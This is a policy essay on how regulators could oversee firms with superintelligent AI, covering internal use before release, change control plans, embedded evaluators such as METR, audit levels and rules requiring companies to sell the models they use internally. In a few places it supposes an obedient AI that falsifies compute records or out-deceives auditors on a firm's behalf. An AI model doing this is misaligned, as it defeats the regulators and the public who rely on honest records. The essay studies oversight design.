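A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a new drug. It earns nothing from the drug until the regulator approves it, so it has a strong reason to produce the evidence. The regulator's statisticians can judge the trial even if they could not have invented the drug themselves.

A firm with superintelligent AI might not need to sell it. The firm could instead use the AI to trade, design products or build the next model, and a rule that applied only at release would then never take effect. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to IAPS's guide *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

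Lawmakers could make the rule apply from a model's first internal use. According to IAPS, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to report on the risks of internal use, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. But developers write these reports themselves and don't have to wait for approval. The federal government has asked for less. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump ordered a scheme in June 2026 for examining frontier models before their public release, but it is voluntary, so companies that stay out don't have to prove anything.

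Putting the burden of proof on the firm would still be useful, because a regulator that rejects any safety argument it can't follow gives the firm a reason to find one that people can follow. The firm would also have a reason to lobby for a lower standard.

### Approving changes in advance

Approval before release also assumes that the product will stay much the same afterwards. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change, which is awkward for software that improves with retraining. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what counts as a pass, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again,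 but any other significant change needs a new review.

Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided the new version still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The company would have to apply again if it wanted the software to recommend treatment as well.

This method works fairly well even when the regulator can't foresee every danger, because the FDA lists the changes it permits and any other change is outside the plan by default. Someone still has to notice the change, which is easy when stroke software starts recommending drugs. It can be harder with a general-purpose model, because its developers may discover some of its abilities only after training it, and a firm that wanted to hide a new ability would not report it.

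Fast progress would make the reviews hard to complete. Suppose a plan requires a new review each time a model's capability doubles. If capability doubles every four months, the regulator has three reviews a year. If it doubles every 47 days, which is roughly what Anthropic's acceleration could imply, the regulator has nearly eight, and a three-month review would still be under way when the next was due.

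*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for audits of AI companies. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if a key assumption stopped being true. Automated monitoring would look for such changes between full audits, because a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A device maker needs the FDA's permission to go beyond its plan, but an AI company could carry on after a finding lapsed unless a law prevented it.

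### Inspectors inside the firm

American bank regulators station examiners permanently at the largest banks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this practice when he promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company much like an employee's. OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic gave this access to METR in October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly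 whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Excluding architecture may matter, because a model's architecture can affect whether it reasons in words people can read. *Total research transparency would be nice* compares asking companies about their architectures to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

Other evaluators have less access or less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant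 business with the companies they assess.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors in October. The company had just dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, one of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and inspectors learn much less when staff are afraid.

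Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

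The companies also wanted more control than they had promised in public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as recently as 5 October both companies sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. The talks also covered having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second restriction would protect trade secrets but make it harder to compare companies. A public regulator with a duty of secrecy could make those comparisons.

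A law that gave inspectors public funding, more colleagues and a right to stay on site would help, but it might not be enough. The OCC had examiners stationed at JPMorgan while the London trades grew, and it still learned their size from the press.

Superintelligent AI might do work that no employee of the company could follow, a further difficulty that no law on access could remove. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. Evaluators with an employee's access could not follow that work either, so they would still face the expertise gap after closing the information gap. Their access might reduce the calendar lag, though. If the internal tools included the company's newest models, evaluators could use each model as soon as the staff could,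 although it would still obey the company.

Stronger secrecy would make the public depend even more on auditors. *AI 2040 transparency plan* discusses a proposal to put all frontier research in a secure data centre and bar the researchers and auditors there from leaving or sending information out. Outsiders would know so little that they would have to trust the auditors completely.

### Hiring from industry

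Governments that hired engineers from industry gained expertise because the engineers brought their knowledge with them. A recruit from a firm with superintelligent AI could not explain work that only the AI understands, but could tell an agency where the firm keeps its logs, who gives the AI its orders and which questions executives avoid. The UK's AI Security Institute would therefore still benefit from having former OpenAI and Google employees.

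Brundage and colleagues want people to wait before moving between AI companies and auditing jobs, in either direction. The wait makes auditors less likely to favour a former or future employer, but the faster the technology changes, the more outdated their experience becomes in the meantime. If AI capability doubles every four months, someone who left a firm and waited a year would have worked only with AI an eighth as capable as the firm's current models.

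### Checks by the firm's own employees

The Boeing engineers who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA could at least object, and some reported undue pressure. An obedient AI in their place would approve whatever the firm wanted. The Boeing case shows that the checkers should be independent of the firm, which matters more as AI takes over their work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies largely on the companies themselves. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

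On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed to set up the team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The accord sets no penalty for a company that fails its audit.

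An Illinois law requires the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, although they hire the auditors themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that California will soon start to designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. If the state holds these organisations to high standards, developers will find it harder to choose a lenient one.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the AI industry should have its own regulator, modelled on FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, which was still a proposal in December. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and the SEC supervises it. An AI regulator would have no comparable federal law to enforce. They also cite the advocacy group Better Markets, which sees little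 evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC's backing. The SEC's long wait for its audit trail is another reason for caution about self-regulation, because the SEC had given that job to organisations it regulates.

Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 design is more detailed. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and would have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. The design grades audits at four levels:

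- Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on information from the company.
- Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements.
- Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible in January. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

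A regulator would need level 4 for a firm whose obedient AI could deceive better than any person. The design would also create a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The design has no legal force, and how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies is still unresolved.

### Acting before the gap opens

Past regulators who acted late could still understand the evidence, but a regulator that waited for a disaster at a firm with superintelligent AI might not be able to.

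The measures adopted in 2026 are slow compared with the technology. In December, Illinois's first annual audits were at least a year away, enough time for three doublings if AI doubles every four months. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal group that President Trump announced in October, has until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that many current efforts assume a public body with deep technical and legal skills, that no such body exists, and that Congress should create one. Such an agency takes years to build, so a government cannot set one up in an emergency.

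### Selling whatever the firm uses

To stop the gap from opening, Cotra proposes on Planned Obsolescence that companies be required to offer for sale any model they use internally. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to sell the three models it was using but had not released by early November 2026. A regulator could have bought them at once, which would have almost eliminated the part of its lag caused by withholding.

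*Model access for third parties* lists several ways outsiders get worse models than a company's own staff. The company may never release its best model, may release it late, or may add safeguards that block some requests. Cotra's rule would deal with the first two, but safeguards are harder to handle. If the company could sell a version that refused to write attack code, its staff would keep an ability that buyers lacked. If it had to sell the version its staff used, anyone who could pay, including criminals and hostile governments, would get that ability. In June the US government blocked even Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, for all foreign nationals.

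Companies could instead sell the full version only to vetted buyers, including regulators. That would shorten the regulator's lag and spread dangerous abilities less widely, but most rivals and researchers would stay behind. Somebody would also have to decide which buyers to approve. *Model access for third parties* mentions a worry about governments having much better access than the public.

Cotra acknowledges that someone would have to verify compliance. Companies keep changing their models during training, so the law would have to define when an altered model counts as a new one. The verifier could compare a company's use of computing power with the models it has for sale. That would require trustworthy records, which an obedient AI could falsify. A company could also obey the letter of the rule by charging a price that nobody would pay.

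Even if few outsiders bought the models, the rule would reduce the reward for pulling ahead in secret. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* makes a similar case for transparency about internal models, as an addition to direct safety rules. That approach doesn't require officials to judge whether a model is safe, which helps a regulator with less expertise than the firms it oversees.

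### Objections to a powerful regulator

A regulator with resident inspectors, AI as capable as the companies' own and the power to halt any model would be dangerous, in part because companies might capture it. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. An agency that depended on the leading firm for its information and its AI would be especially easy to influence. But voluntary schemes are no safer from capture, since the firm chooses its inspectors and often pays them.

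Another objection is that early rules may be impossible to undo and may grow to cover far more than intended. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. A government determined to prevent all misuse of AI would therefore have to stop people from using the models directly. Regulation meant to close the gap with AI companies would then help create it, because the public would get a restricted service while the staff of a few companies kept full access and gained enormous advantages from it.

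In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how government control could expand through a series of reasonable questions. Security officials first ask whether users can strip the safeguards from an open model. Then they ask whether competitors could copy a closed model by training on its answers, whether customers could get round its safeguards, and whether someone could steal it from a data centre. Companies can answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time, and officials who want certainty respond with tighter control.

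Leicht also thinks a government could keep that control indefinitely. AI depends on chips and data centres that a state can monitor, and the state could use the most advanced AI to detect rival projects and stay ahead of them. Citizens would then face the government much as a regulator faces a firm with superintelligent AI, except that the government would also command the police and the army.

He expects governments to take control of advanced AI anyway, so he wants to divide that control between intelligence services and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Dividing control would also make capture harder, but officials who need one another's consent could not halt a model as quickly as the Commerce Department halted Fable 5.

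These objections apply more strongly to some powers than others. A licensing system lets officials decide who may use AI, while requiring firms to keep logs and admit inspectors only gives officials information. A legislature could also give an early law an expiry date, so that bad rules would lapse unless a later vote renewed them. Delaying legislation does not keep the state weak, since the US government halted two AI models in June 2026 without a law designed for that purpose.
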